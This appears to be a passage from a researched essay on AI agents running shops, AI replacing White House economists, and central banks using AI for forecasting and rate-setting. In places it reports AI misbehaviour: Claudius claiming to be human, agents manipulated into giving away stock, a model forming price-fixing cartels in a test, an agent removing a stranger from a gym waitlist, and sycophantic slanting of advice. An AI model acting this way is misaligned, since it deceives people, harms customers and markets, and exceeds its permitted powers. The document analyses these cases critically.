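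Luna was too lenient. Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner, and Felix Carson, a remaining worker, agrees. Carson also told Time that working for an AI was "nauseating" but that he needed the job, as quoted in Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. Petersson doubts that the leniency will last, since developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, mentions a model that formed price-fixing cartels in most runs of another Andon Labs test. This fits his worry, although that test didn't involve managing employees.

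### The shop's finances

Luna said in April that it could make a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, and they were right. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later.

Five months' rent alone would be $37,500. If the rent came out of that balance, the shop's sales must have paid for nearly everything else, including the stock, the painters, a mural, the security system and the wages. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. At an assumed $20 an hour, they would cost about $7,000 a month, or some $30,000 between the opening and mid-August. A shop with few customers is unlikely to have earned that much on top of the cost of its goods. Andon Labs therefore probably pays the rent, the wages or both from other funds. If the rent is separate, the cash spent on the shop by August was about $76,000, not counting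 any wages paid from other funds.

Luna's own figures lead to the same conclusion. In April it estimated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even. If half of that went on buying the goods, as is common in retail, $250 a day would remain, or $7,500 in a 30-day month. That would cover the rent and leave nothing for wages.

Time partly blamed the losses on Luna's lenient management, but lateness cannot explain much of them. If each of the 17 late arrivals cost the shop a full hour of sales, and it was selling at its break-even rate over an eight-hour day, the lost sales would total about $1,060. The rent and a range of goods that too few people want are more likely causes. A reporter for SFGATE, a local news site, visited the shop in September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up the visit in its headline as no customers, nothing useful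 and "losing money fast".

### The vending machine and the café

Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic then gave it a newer model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, and extended the trial to New York and London. Revenue rose and weeks with losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic still found Claudius worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

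The newer model and the tools arrived together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. An inventory program that displays the purchase price makes it harder for any model to sell below cost. The better tools and models also did not make such agents hard to fool. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Wall Street Journal reporters had persuaded an AI-run vending machine from the same partnership to give away its entire stock.

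Andon Labs has an AI agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

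Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 kronor in sales, or about $5,000, and lost money on one event it accepted for the exposure. That suggests the café did more business than the San Francisco shop, but the sales figure leaves out costs. A café also has an easier start than a gift shop, since people buy coffee every day.

### Memory and judgement

Some of these failures came from lost or neglected information, such as the missing rota, the unanswered emails and the 11 late arrivals that Luna did not record. Others happened even though the agent had the relevant facts. For example, Mona proposed cooking the eggs in the oven just after learning that the café had no stove.

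One way to tell them apart is to give the agent the missing information and see whether it still makes the mistake. With the handbook in view, Luna did act, but it proposed a verbal warning when its own policy allowed a written one after three late arrivals. So the lost handbook explains part of the delay, and leniency explains the rest. The July incident supports this reading, because Luna didn't need the handbook to spot the problem. An employee who had said they would be 30 minutes late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna, by then running on Fable 5, logged "no issue".

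Yet Luna could be strict about a single event. When the employee messaged during a shift to say they were going out, Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave" and reported to the Board that the door camera showed the shop empty. Luna seems to have handled single events better than a pattern spread over weeks, to which it reacted badly.

Failures of memory are easier to fix with outside tools than failures of judgement. A timekeeping program can count late arrivals and send the agent a reminder with the policy attached, much as Project Vend's new tools reduced its losses. Judgement has improved less clearly. Claudius was still gullible with a better model, and Fable 5 excused a longer delay than the one its predecessor had mishandled, though a single incident can't establish that Fable 5 is more lenient.

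### From one shop to a large firm

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The company does gain from attention, and most of the evidence about the dismissal comes from logs that it chose to release. But those logs make its product look forgetful and its staff look heavy-handed, details the company would have left out of a pure advertisement.

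The larger weakness is that nobody gave a human manager the same budget, street and rent for comparison. Many new shops lose money in their first months, so a trial of ten shops, five of them run by humans, would give a much better idea of how much of the loss Luna caused. One shop is enough to show that a kind of failure happens, but we would need more shops to estimate how often it does.

A large firm would catch some of these errors. It has payroll software, a personnel department and a purchasing limit that would stop an order for 1,000 toilet seat covers. But people would also have far more opportunities to deceive its agents, and the sums at stake would be larger. Andon Labs could supervise Luna closely because it had only one shop to watch in San Francisco. If a retailer with 2,000 branches assigned an employee to remind each agent of its own rules, it would need as many people as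 if it had hired a manager for every branch.

Such a firm would also need agents that stay within the powers it gives them. Luna mostly did too little, but The Next Web mentions an agent in Australia that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list because the software interface allowed it.

Almost everything Luna did was routine management. Its record there is mixed, but it did furnish a shop, find workers and keep the shop open for months. The experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent can make strategic decisions, because Andon Labs made the main one, to open a shop on Union Street, before Luna started. A harder test would give an agent the $100,000 and the rent, and let it decide whether to open a shop there.

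## Could AI replace the White House's economists? The dispute of autumn 2026

At Andon Market, people made the largest commitment and an AI agent did most of the daily work. In October 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, described a similar division of labour for the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He chaired the council from August 2013 to January 2017 as Barack Obama's chief economist, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Jason Furman*. Several people who had worked there objected, mostly because they thought he had misjudged its purpose.

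### How the council's advice reaches a president

Congress created the council in 1946 to give the president "objective economic advice". It has a chair, other members and a small staff. Some of the staff are experienced economists on leave from universities or on loan from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and other agencies. Others are recent graduates and graduate students.

The council cannot set a tax or fund a programme. The statistical agencies give the chair new figures on jobs or inflation shortly before publication, and the staff explain them in a memo for the president. They also answer questions from the president and comment on other departments' proposals. The chair presents the council's view at meetings with senior officials, and the president decides, often after hearing quite different advice from others. The council also publishes the annual Economic Report of the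 President.

### What Furman would hand over

Furman imagined having to choose between today's AI systems and 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working towards them. He would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems", he told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*. He would still need people to attend meetings and to talk to the press and Congress, but he called that "a fraction of what we did". He thinks AI systems are now faster and more reliable at most of the rest.

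Claudia Sahm, who worked on the council's staff under Furman, replied in a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint republished. She reports that Furman considers the chair's job safe, and that after criticism from former staff he called instead for an "AI-intensive CEA with only a skeleton staff". Under that proposal, AI would still largely replace the recent graduates and graduate students, because Furman could not justify jobs that consisted mostly of work an AI could do. He admits this reasoning would have eliminated his own job as a junior economist at the council under Bill Clinton.

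In both versions, the AI would do the analysis, the chair would advise and the president would set economic policy. Furman's proposal therefore fits the view that leaders should make strategic decisions themselves, although the people who prepare the analysis influence which options a president considers.

Furman's original choice was also artificial, because a council chair can have both economists and AI. Suppose the council's work is worth 60 with economists alone, 80 with AI alone and 100 with both (the figures are invented). Furman would be right to prefer AI to the economists, but dismissing them would still reduce the value of the work from 100 to 80. Whether to keep them depends on how much they add to what AI can do alone, and comparing the two does not measure that.

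### Econvitals as evidence

Furman's main evidence is Econvitals, a free website he opened to the public on 23 October. It tracks the US economy, rates Federal Reserve officials' speeches by how strongly they favour higher or lower interest rates, and sends briefings on new data. Furman built it in his spare time with some help from research assistants and a great deal from Claude. OpenAI's Codex cross-checked the work. Irwin writes that such a service used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. The Russian news agency Prime (2026), summarising a Bloomberg article, reports that the site recreates much of the analytical capacity of the 35-person council Furman once ran.

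Other economists find the site useful. Menzie Chinn, who writes the blog Econbrowser, called it the new "go to" website and added it to his students' reading links (Chinn 2026, *EconVitals*). Two weeks later he recommended Furman's analysis of the AI investment boom, which used the site's economic simulator, and reproduced some of the charts (Chinn 2026, *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*). The simulator is based on FRB/US, a model of the American economy. AI made the model easier to use, but Federal Reserve economists had already done the hard thinking in developing it over decades.

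According to EconoTimes' *Jason Furman Says Econvitals System Has More Than 500,000 Lines of Code* (2026), Furman has not examined the code. He says it was "all vibe coded", meaning he told an AI what he wanted and it wrote the program. Claude's briefings go out without human review. Furman writes occasional posts himself, and AI tools copyedit and fact-check them.

He told Irwin that with fact-checking agents the output is "completely reliable", and that worries about invented facts reflect outdated or incompetent use. Deloitte's false references came from GPT-4o, an older model, so they do not refute him. But he offers no error count. Anyone can check a copied unemployment rate against the official one, but the site also calculates its own measures of underlying inflation and labour costs, and a mistake in those calculations could go unnoticed because nobody has read the code. A fair test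 would mix the site's briefings with old council memos, hide who wrote them, and have economists check every figure and calculation.

Furman has also built Paperwright, a system that finds data, runs the analysis, writes an economics paper and puts it through its own referees. On the morning of the interview published as *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman, 2026), he asked it in one sentence how Britain's minimum-wage increase had affected jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later, after he had taught a class and had lunch, it had produced a 90-page paper. A paper's length and the speed at which it was written are weak evidence that its conclusion is right, and referees built into the same system may miss the same errors as the author. His interviewer, Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, asked how policymakers will know which studies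 to believe once every side in a debate can produce competent-looking ones overnight.

### Bernstein on reading the room

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Joe Biden, thinks Furman underestimates how much of the work is tailored to the president. He wrote that officials want to know how markets will react to an inflation report, but are more interested in how it fits the administration's agenda or "the president's trip today to Iowa". Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, also quotes his view that "reading-the-room is paramount" in a White House, and that AI is bad at it and probably always will be.

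The Iowa example is one of the easier problems to solve. The president's schedule and policy plans are written down, and a model that has them can relate an inflation report to farm incomes in Iowa. Noticing that the treasury secretary went quiet when someone mentioned tariffs is harder, because it requires being in the room and knowing something about how he usually behaves. AI will probably have that limit as long as officials settle policy face to face. But the chair does most of this observing, and Furman would keep a human chair. Junior staff who never attend the meeting depend on the chair's account of it, which she could equally give to an AI.

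Tailoring is also risky. If a chair tells a model what the president hopes to hear, sycophancy may lead it to slant its analysis that way. Human staff face the same temptation. The title of one paper on the council's White House research page, *Preserving and Expanding Low Tax Rates to Create American Economic Prosperity*, already takes the president's side, though the paper's analysis may be sound.

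### Hayek on knowledge that stays local

Bernstein's objection resembles a much older argument about central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a planning board could not run an economy even with plenty of data, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. Such knowledge is too local and changes too quickly to reach a board as statistics, which also lump together things that differ in important ways.

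Hayek's solution was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know what happened to the supply, and nobody has to collect their knowledge of which products can be made without tin.

Hayek's argument supports the claim that models lack context, but it applies to human advisers as well. The council's economists also work in Washington and rely largely on statistics. The argument is a reason to leave decisions to people on the spot where possible, but not a general reason to prefer a human at the centre to a machine.

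People do have better access to some local knowledge. An economist on loan from the Federal Reserve knows which former colleague to call about an odd figure, and the colleague may tell her things he wouldn't put in an email. An AI agent can make calls too, as Luna did when it interviewed job applicants, but officials may be more guarded with a system that stores every word.

Giving a model more documents answers part of Hayek's objection, because it supplies recorded facts that were left out of the prompt. Computers can also work through millions of individual records without reducing them to averages, which Hayek could hardly have expected in 1945. But neither supplies knowledge that nobody has recorded. A White House could transcribe every meeting and feed the transcripts to a model, but people speak more carefully when they know they are on the record, and they would save their frank remarks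 for private conversations. Some knowledge does not exist until someone has to act. For example, a factory owner may not know what price would persuade her to sell until a buyer makes an offer.

A model also has to use the documents well. In the trendslop study, adding detail about a company usually didn't change the recommendation. Better models may fix that, but the shortage of candid, current information will probably last.

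### Sahm on stopping bad ideas

Sahm thinks the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas. Her example is Kenneth Arrow, who worked on the council's staff in the 1960s and later won a Nobel prize in economics. He often said the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo there opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. The government went on studying nuclear excavation for a canal until 1970, but the memo put the objection on record.

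Sahm writes that AI models, unlike people, tend not to call out bad ideas. But in a small test by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, some models objected to wrong premises more often than others, so developers can probably get models to object more.

Ordering a model to criticise everything would not solve the problem. Suppose half the plans that reach the council are bad, and an economist objects to 90 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. When she objects, there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan is bad. A model that objects to every plan catches all the bad ones, but a plan it objects to is still only 50 per cent likely to be bad, the same as before the objection.

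Sahm's better argument is that many staff economists can object more freely because they have another job to go back to. The council's chair and members are political appointees, chosen partly because they share the president's priorities, and in her experience they dissent less often than the staff. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the vice chairman, Christopher Phelan, is himself on leave from the University of Minnesota. Still, an aide who dislikes an economist's objection has to argue with her or overrule her, and she can resign and explain why. With an AI model, the aide can reword the question until the objection no longer appears in the output, without anyone else finding out.

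However clever the model is, this limit would remain as long as the people whose plans need criticism also control the model's instructions. A White House could reduce the problem by keeping every answer and letting an outside body inspect the record, though a president would have to agree to that. Furman's revised proposal also partly answers the objection, because it would mainly affect junior staff and might spare some of the experienced economists Sahm has in mind.

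Sahm also defends the junior staff, writing that people who have not yet absorbed every tenet of economics are often the best at noticing when something does not add up. In 2013, for example, Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce a well-known result about public debt and growth by two Harvard economists and found that their spreadsheet had left out five countries. AI can now rerun published calculations in bulk, so a chair could order such checks before anyone becomes suspicious. It is less clear that a model would signal that a project itself makes no sense, as junior staff do with what Sahm calls a confused look.

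### Questions without an answer yet

The most intense project of Sahm's year at the council began with a magazine article. Its author admitted that an unexpected $400 bill would force him to borrow or sell something, and a survey suggested that almost half the country was in the same position. The president wanted to know how that could be true seven years into a recovery. The staff pulled every data set they could find, wrote several memos and discussed them with him more than once. Sahm writes that AI would have sped up the data work but could not have written a better answer, "because nobody had one yet".

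That doesn't follow, because a model may find an answer that people have missed, and several economists with the same data had failed too. Furman himself considers AI less creative than the best people, but he is judging the models of 2026. Irwin notes that what counts as routine work changes with every new version.

Sahm is more convincing about what happened afterwards. She kept thinking about the puzzle, and a few years later she was running the Federal Reserve survey that contained the $400 question. Another council project contributed to her best-known work, the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. An AI system can store an open question for years, but at present somebody has to tell it to work on the question again.

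### More economists, or fewer?

Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in Donald Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, reports the opposite of what Furman expects. He built AI tools at two federal offices, which made research better and quicker, so people asked for more of it and the offices "needed more economists rather than fewer". Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Making something cheaper to produce can raise demand so much that producers use more labour or fuel in total.

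Whether AI increases the need for economists depends on how much demand for their studies grows. If a study takes 100 hours and an office does ten a year, it needs 1,000 hours of economists' time. If AI halves the time per study, the office needs more economists only if it does more than 20 studies a year. If later models cut the time to five hours, that threshold rises to 200. Mulligan gives no such figures.

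His experience may also fit a large department better than the council. Health and Human Services runs hundreds of programmes that could usefully be evaluated, but the council writes mainly for the president, who will not have more time to read when memos become easier to produce. The work of choosing and checking information could grow, however. Brad DeLong, an economist quoted by EconoTimes, argues that when figures and summaries are easy to produce, it matters more to decide which information deserves attention. If lobbyists can get a 90-page paper written in a morning, the president will need someone to find its flaws.

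### Where senior economists come from

Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it "very, very empowering" that a senior person can now go far with just an idea, without depending on anyone. Econvitals is an example. Furman can probably tell at a glance when an inflation estimate looks wrong, and a new graduate with the same software could not. But he learned to do that partly in the kind of junior job he would now cut.

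Sahm notes that his staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab, run economic policy at the Treasury and a Federal Reserve institute, and serve in later administrations. "No model does that," she wrote. The list does not show how much the council taught them, since the council recruits people who would probably have done well elsewhere. Furman nevertheless shares the concern. According to Prime, he warns that the greatest risk of AI may be that it destroys the way people learn the jobs that remain. Wong imagines a profession in which nobody replaces the ageing experts and AI comes up with the ideas, and calls it "a disaster waiting to happen".

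The evidence that AI has begun to replace workers is disputed. *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (Hindustan Times, June 2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and colleagues, which found that young people's employment fell sharply in occupations exposed to AI. The article objects that the fall began with the first release of ChatGPT, when that version was not nearly good enough to replace anyone.

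The problem would exist even if every office acted sensibly. Suppose a junior economist costs $100,000 a year and produces analysis worth $90,000 (the figures are invented), so training her costs the office $10,000. If AI can do the same analysis for $5,000, the office is paying $95,000 to train her, and another employer will probably get most of the benefit when she leaves. Each office saves money by not hiring junior economists, but if they all do this, in 20 years they will all have trouble finding an economist experienced enough to serve as chair.

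This problem comes from using AI, not from limits on what it can do, and better models make it worse. The United States already deals with a similar problem in medicine by paying hospitals to train new doctors through Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. A council that wanted future economists could likewise pay for training openly and give its juniors work that teaches them something, even when a machine would finish it sooner. Sahm agrees with Furman that "babysitting bots" would waste juniors' time. She would have them use the hours AI saves to go back to the researchers the council cites and ask whether they still believe their findings.

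## Central banks: forecasting with AI and deciding on interest rates

Unlike the Council of Economic Advisers, which can only advise, a central bank makes decisions. Its staff forecast growth and inflation, and its board or committee then sets the policy rate, the interest rate that influences what banks charge for mortgages and business loans. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which slows inflation but usually leads to job losses. Much of the effect takes a year or more to appear.

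A single rate decision is less strategic than a merger because it is easier to reverse. The Federal Reserve's committee has eight scheduled meetings a year and can change course at the next one, though that won't restore jobs lost in the meantime. The more lasting choices are the inflation target, how much weight to give to unemployment, and whether to follow a fixed rule. Central banks now use machines for a good deal of their forecasting, but there is no sign that any has handed over those choices.

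### What central banks already delegate

Statistical offices publish a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) weeks after the quarter ends. Central banks therefore use data that arrive sooner to estimate growth in the current quarter, a practice economists call nowcasting. Aleš Michl, governor of the Czech National Bank, discussed this work in *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture he gave at Kyoto University in autumn 2026.

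EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that since 2023 the bank has compared two GDP forecasts made on the same day from the same data, which include electricity consumption and truck traffic. Economists produced one by combining all the bank's models with their own judgement. A single machine-learning program, a random forest, produced the other without human intervention. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the program's was 0.22. If the economy grew by 0.5 per cent, an error of that size would put the estimate at about 0.3 or 0.7 per cent.

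A random forest averages the forecasts of many simple models, in this case 1,000, each built from a random part of the data. Each model is a tree of yes-or-no questions that sort past quarters into groups. For example, the first question might be whether truck traffic rose by more than 1 per cent, and the next whether electricity use fell. The tree's forecast is the average growth in the group that the present quarter falls into. Individual trees make large errors, but these partly cancel out in the average because the trees are built from different data.

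The contest was fairer than most because the bank ran it in real time, so the program had no access to the actual outcomes. But it covers 15 quarters at most, and if the economists' error had been 0.15 points larger in just one of them, the two average errors would be equal. The economists may also have seen the program's forecast, since they used all the bank's models. In that case, their judgement added very little to the program's estimate. Michl expects the program to be better soon, though he also said that "the judge remains human".

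The European Central Bank (ECB) is more cautious about growth forecasts. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, describe machine learning as a complement to the ECB's main GDP models and "still in an experimental phase". It also uses machine learning to forecast inflation and to assess inflation risks in real time, according to Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*

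A risk forecast gives the chances of different outcomes as well as the most likely one. In April, Michl (2026) presented the Czech central bank's new inflation model of this type in *Governor's Lecture at MIT*. The model is a forest that keeps all the outcomes from comparable past periods instead of only their average. In a hypothetical example where inflation went above 4 per cent in 10 of 100 equally comparable cases, the model would put that risk at 10 per cent. Michl denies that the model is a black box, because it also shows where the risks come from. Recently, they came mostly from food, fuel and foreign prices, which Czech interest rates can do little to change.

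Central banks also use language models to read and write. Nakamura's slides on the Bank of Japan describe a team of AI agents, one for each financial market, that draft reports from market data and news for economists to edit. Lupa.cz's *ČNB založila sekci pro AI* reports that AI has helped the Czech National Bank process a rush of applications under the European Union's rules for crypto-asset firms.

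Reading at this scale can produce information that nobody had before. *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to extract managers' expectations about the economy from more than 120,000 transcripts of company conference calls. The resulting score helped predict GDP growth up to ten quarters ahead, beyond what surveys of forecasters could do. This partly answers Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, although managers on a public call say only what they want investors to hear.

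### Chatbots as inflation forecasters

Getting a forecast from a chatbot is cheaper than building a model for the purpose, and several central banks have tried it. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes how the bank asked chatbots to forecast inflation a year ahead from each quarter between early 2019 and late 2024, using only information available at the time. OpenAI's o1 had a root mean square error, a measure that gives large misses the most weight, of 5.28, compared with 5.48 for the bank's own core model. The chatbot did better while inflation was rising.

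The bank nevertheless concluded that AI could not yet replace traditional models, according to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI's limits as inflation forecasting tool*. That was sensible, because OpenAI released o1 in 2024, after the surge it was supposed to forecast, and telling the model to ignore later information doesn't remove that information. Both errors were also very large for forecasts meant to help keep inflation near 2 per cent.

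A study by Huiyi Li of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and her collaborators dealt with the memory problem by dividing the forecasts according to what ChatGPT could have read. Klement, in *AI can’t even forecast inflation*, summarises the comparison with a model that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes:

| Period forecast | Could ChatGPT have read the result? | ChatGPT's error compared with the Cleveland model's |
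|---|---|---|
| Up to April 2023 | Yes | More than 2 times as large |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | Possibly | More than 12 times |
| From May 2024 | No | More than 7 times |

Klement's conclusion that ChatGPT is "absolutely useless for economics" goes too far, because the Cleveland model's error in the last period was tiny, and seven times a tiny error may still be small. If the Cleveland model missed by 0.05 points, for example, ChatGPT would have missed by 0.35. The first row is stronger evidence against ChatGPT, because it lost there even though it might have remembered the answer.

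*LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth* (André, Bessec and Goulby, 2025) found that the French central bank's models beat language models in stable periods but did worse in exceptional ones such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The language models had only their training data to draw on. They may have accounted for the economic effects of closing shops, which the bank's models could not do. But the 2020 collapse is also the event whose figures they are most likely to have memorised, which could also explain their better results.

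Human forecasters do badly in such periods too. *Limits of Forecasting in the Face of Economic Shocks* (Soukup, 2025) found that the Czech finance ministry's forecasts became much less accurate after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. The tests of chatbots are also out of date. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Such systems search the news, collect data and compare the answers of several models, while the central banks mostly tested a single chatbot with a short prompt. The tournament asked about all sorts of events, so the result doesn't show that these systems would beat a good inflation model, but it would be unwise to assume that they can't.

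### Simulated rate-setting committees

Some researchers have used language models to predict the rate decision itself, not just the economy. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early version, simulated a five-stage meeting in which each agent played a member of the Federal Reserve's committee. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents economic indicators and the Beige Book, the Fed's regular summary of what businesses around the country are reporting, then had them discuss the options and vote. Its best version, which made the agents reason in short drafts, correctly predicted 93.75 per cent of the decisions of 2023 and 2024.

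The Fed held 16 scheduled meetings in those two years, so the score amounts to 15 out of 16. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the Fed usually repeats its last decision. Predicting that it would raise, hold or cut just as it had at the previous meeting would have given the right direction at 12 of the 16. If the language model's training text ran past 2024, it also included the Fed's actual decisions.

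A similar system did much worse on a longer period. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) covers 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. Each agent starts with a hawkish belief (inclined towards higher rates) or a dovish one (inclined towards lower rates) and revises it during a debate. The full system had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect. For rate rises, for example, F1 combines the share of predicted rises that happened with the share of actual rises that the model predicted. A model that predicted 15 rises when there were 10, and was right about 6, would score 0.40 on the first measure and 0.60 on the second, giving an F1 of 0.48.

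Without the debate, the agents tended strongly to leave the rate unchanged. The Beige Book mattered most to accuracy, which is further evidence that language models can use local knowledge once someone has written it down.

But even a perfect score would mean only that the agents had copied the committee. Central banks badly underestimated the inflation that followed the pandemic, and the Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022. A perfect simulation would have done the same. Such a simulation is useful to a trader who wants to know what the Fed will do next week, but a government that wants to know whether software could set rates better needs a different test.

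### Why a forecast does not settle the rate

Suppose a committee trusts its forecasts completely. If it holds the rate, inflation will be 3.0 per cent and unemployment 4.2 per cent. If it raises the rate, inflation will fall to 2.4 per cent and unemployment will go up to 5.0 per cent. The committee wants inflation of 2 per cent and unemployment of 4.2 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

Economists often compare such outcomes with a loss function, a formula that turns each one into a single number to keep as small as possible:

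L = (inflation − 2)² + λ(unemployment − 4.2)²

Lambda (λ) is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. Holding interest rates leaves inflation 1 point too high and unemployment on target, so the loss is 1.00 whatever the weight. Raising them gives a loss of 0.4² + λ × 0.8², or 0.16 + 0.64λ.

| Option | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3.0% | 4.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
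| Raise | 2.4% | 5.0% | 0.80 | 1.44 |

The committee should raise the rate if λ = 1 and hold it if λ = 2. The two options tie when λ is about 1.31. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about the rate if they use different values of λ.

The weight given to inflation relative to unemployment affects who bears the burden of a decision. In a labour force the size of America's, about 170 million people, the increase in unemployment would put about 1.4 million more people out of work. Lower inflation would benefit everyone who buys things, but only by a small amount each. A household that spends $60,000 a year would save about $360. How many jobs that saving is worth is a value judgement that more data cannot settle.

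Better forecasts still help, and sometimes they resolve the disagreement. If a more accurate model predicted that raising the rate would push unemployment only to 4.7 per cent, the loss from raising would be 0.16 + 0.25λ. That is below 1.00 for any weight below 3.36, so the members who use λ = 1 and those who use λ = 2 would now agree. A disagreement that seems to be about values may turn out to be about facts, and a good forecasting model can reduce it.

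A program could also work out the weight from past decisions. If a committee with these forecasts held the rate, its λ must have been at least 1.31. The simulated committees do something like this without calculating λ, because they learn to imitate members who had their own weights. But both methods only carry forward the old members' priorities, including any that voters have since rejected. A chatbot that recommends a rate without a stated weight still favours one side or the other, possibly without the user or the developer noticing.

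An elected parliament could set in law how much weight to give inflation against unemployment and leave the rest to a machine. Legislators have already done part of this. The EU treaties put price stability first, while Congress gave the Fed the goals of stable prices and maximum employment without saying how to trade one against the other. A precise number would make the trade-off explicit, but legislators may be reluctant to set one because voters could then blame them for it. Setting a number also wouldn't settle whether the forecasts remain valid once people know a machine is acting on them.

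### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation turns out as people expected, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds their expectations. For twenty years the central bank has aimed for 2 per cent and people have expected 2 per cent, with some accidental misses. A model that learns from those years will find, correctly, that each extra point of inflation came with half a point less unemployment. It will then calculate that inflation of 4 per cent would bring unemployment down to 4 per cent. If the bank tries this, it works at first. Then firms and unions come to expect 4 per cent and build it into prices and wages. Unemployment goes back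 to 5 per cent, and inflation is twice what it was. (These figures are invented too.)

This is a distribution shift that the decision causes. More data from the same twenty years would not help, because it would only show the old pattern again. A nowcast is much less exposed to this problem, because trucks carry goods under any interest-rate policy and the forecaster isn't trying to change anything. So a model may be excellent at estimating this quarter's growth and still give bad advice on interest rates.

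Putting an AI in charge of interest rates would itself be a change of policy. Traders would study how the AI reacts, and unions and firms would adjust to what they learned about it. Its training data would contain no period in which people behaved that way.

A central bank might try to get round the problem by surveying simulated people. According to Nakamura's slides, the Bank of Japan has given a language model invented identities, such as a man in his sixties in the Kinki region, asked how prices have changed over the past year and compared the replies with real people's answers. A bank could describe a new policy to thousands of such characters and ask what inflation they expect. But the model learned how people talk from text written under the old policies, so a close match on past surveys would be weak evidence that it can predict how people would react to a new one.

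Human-built models have the same weakness. In 2022 Czech inflation peaked at 18 per cent and the policy rate stood at 7 per cent. According to Michl, the bank's main model implied a rate of 8, 9, 10 per cent or even more. This was a DSGE model (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium), a type that economists developed largely in response to Lucas. It is designed to predict how households and firms will respond to a policy, rather than project past patterns forward. But it left out that companies had started borrowing in euros because Czech rates were so far above those in the euro area, which weakened the effect of Czech rates on them.

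The board distrusted the model and kept the rate at 7 per cent, and by February 2024 inflation was down to 2 per cent. The Czech board had a specific reason to think its model was wrong, unlike Zillow's managers, who overrode theirs mainly to buy more houses. But Michl is describing his own success, and nobody can know what a 9 per cent rate would have done. World energy prices fell at the same time, and Michl cites research that attributes 85 per cent of the swings in Czech inflation to global causes, which suggests that inflation might have fallen at either rate.

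An ordinary random forest forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so it cannot predict a value outside the range it learned from. One trained only on Czech inflation from 2000 to 2019 could not have forecast the 18 per cent reached in 2022. The central bank's board could at least imagine inflation outside that range.

### Rules against discretion

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), for which they later shared a Nobel prize, showed that policymakers who make the best available choice every time can end up with a worse result than if they had committed to a policy in advance. This challenges the case for leaving rates to people, which has so far assumed that their freedom to judge each situation is an advantage.

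The example used for the Lucas critique also shows why a central bank can do better if it is unable to break its promises. The bank promises inflation of 2 per cent. Once unions have signed wage agreements on that basis, it could let inflation rise to 4 per cent and get unemployment down to 4 per cent for a while. Unions expect this, so they ask for wages that allow for 4 per cent inflation. Keeping inflation at 2 per cent would then raise unemployment to 6 per cent, so the bank lets inflation reach 4 per cent, and unemployment is 5 per cent. If the bank had been unable to break its promise, unemployment would have been the same and inflation would have been 2 per cent.

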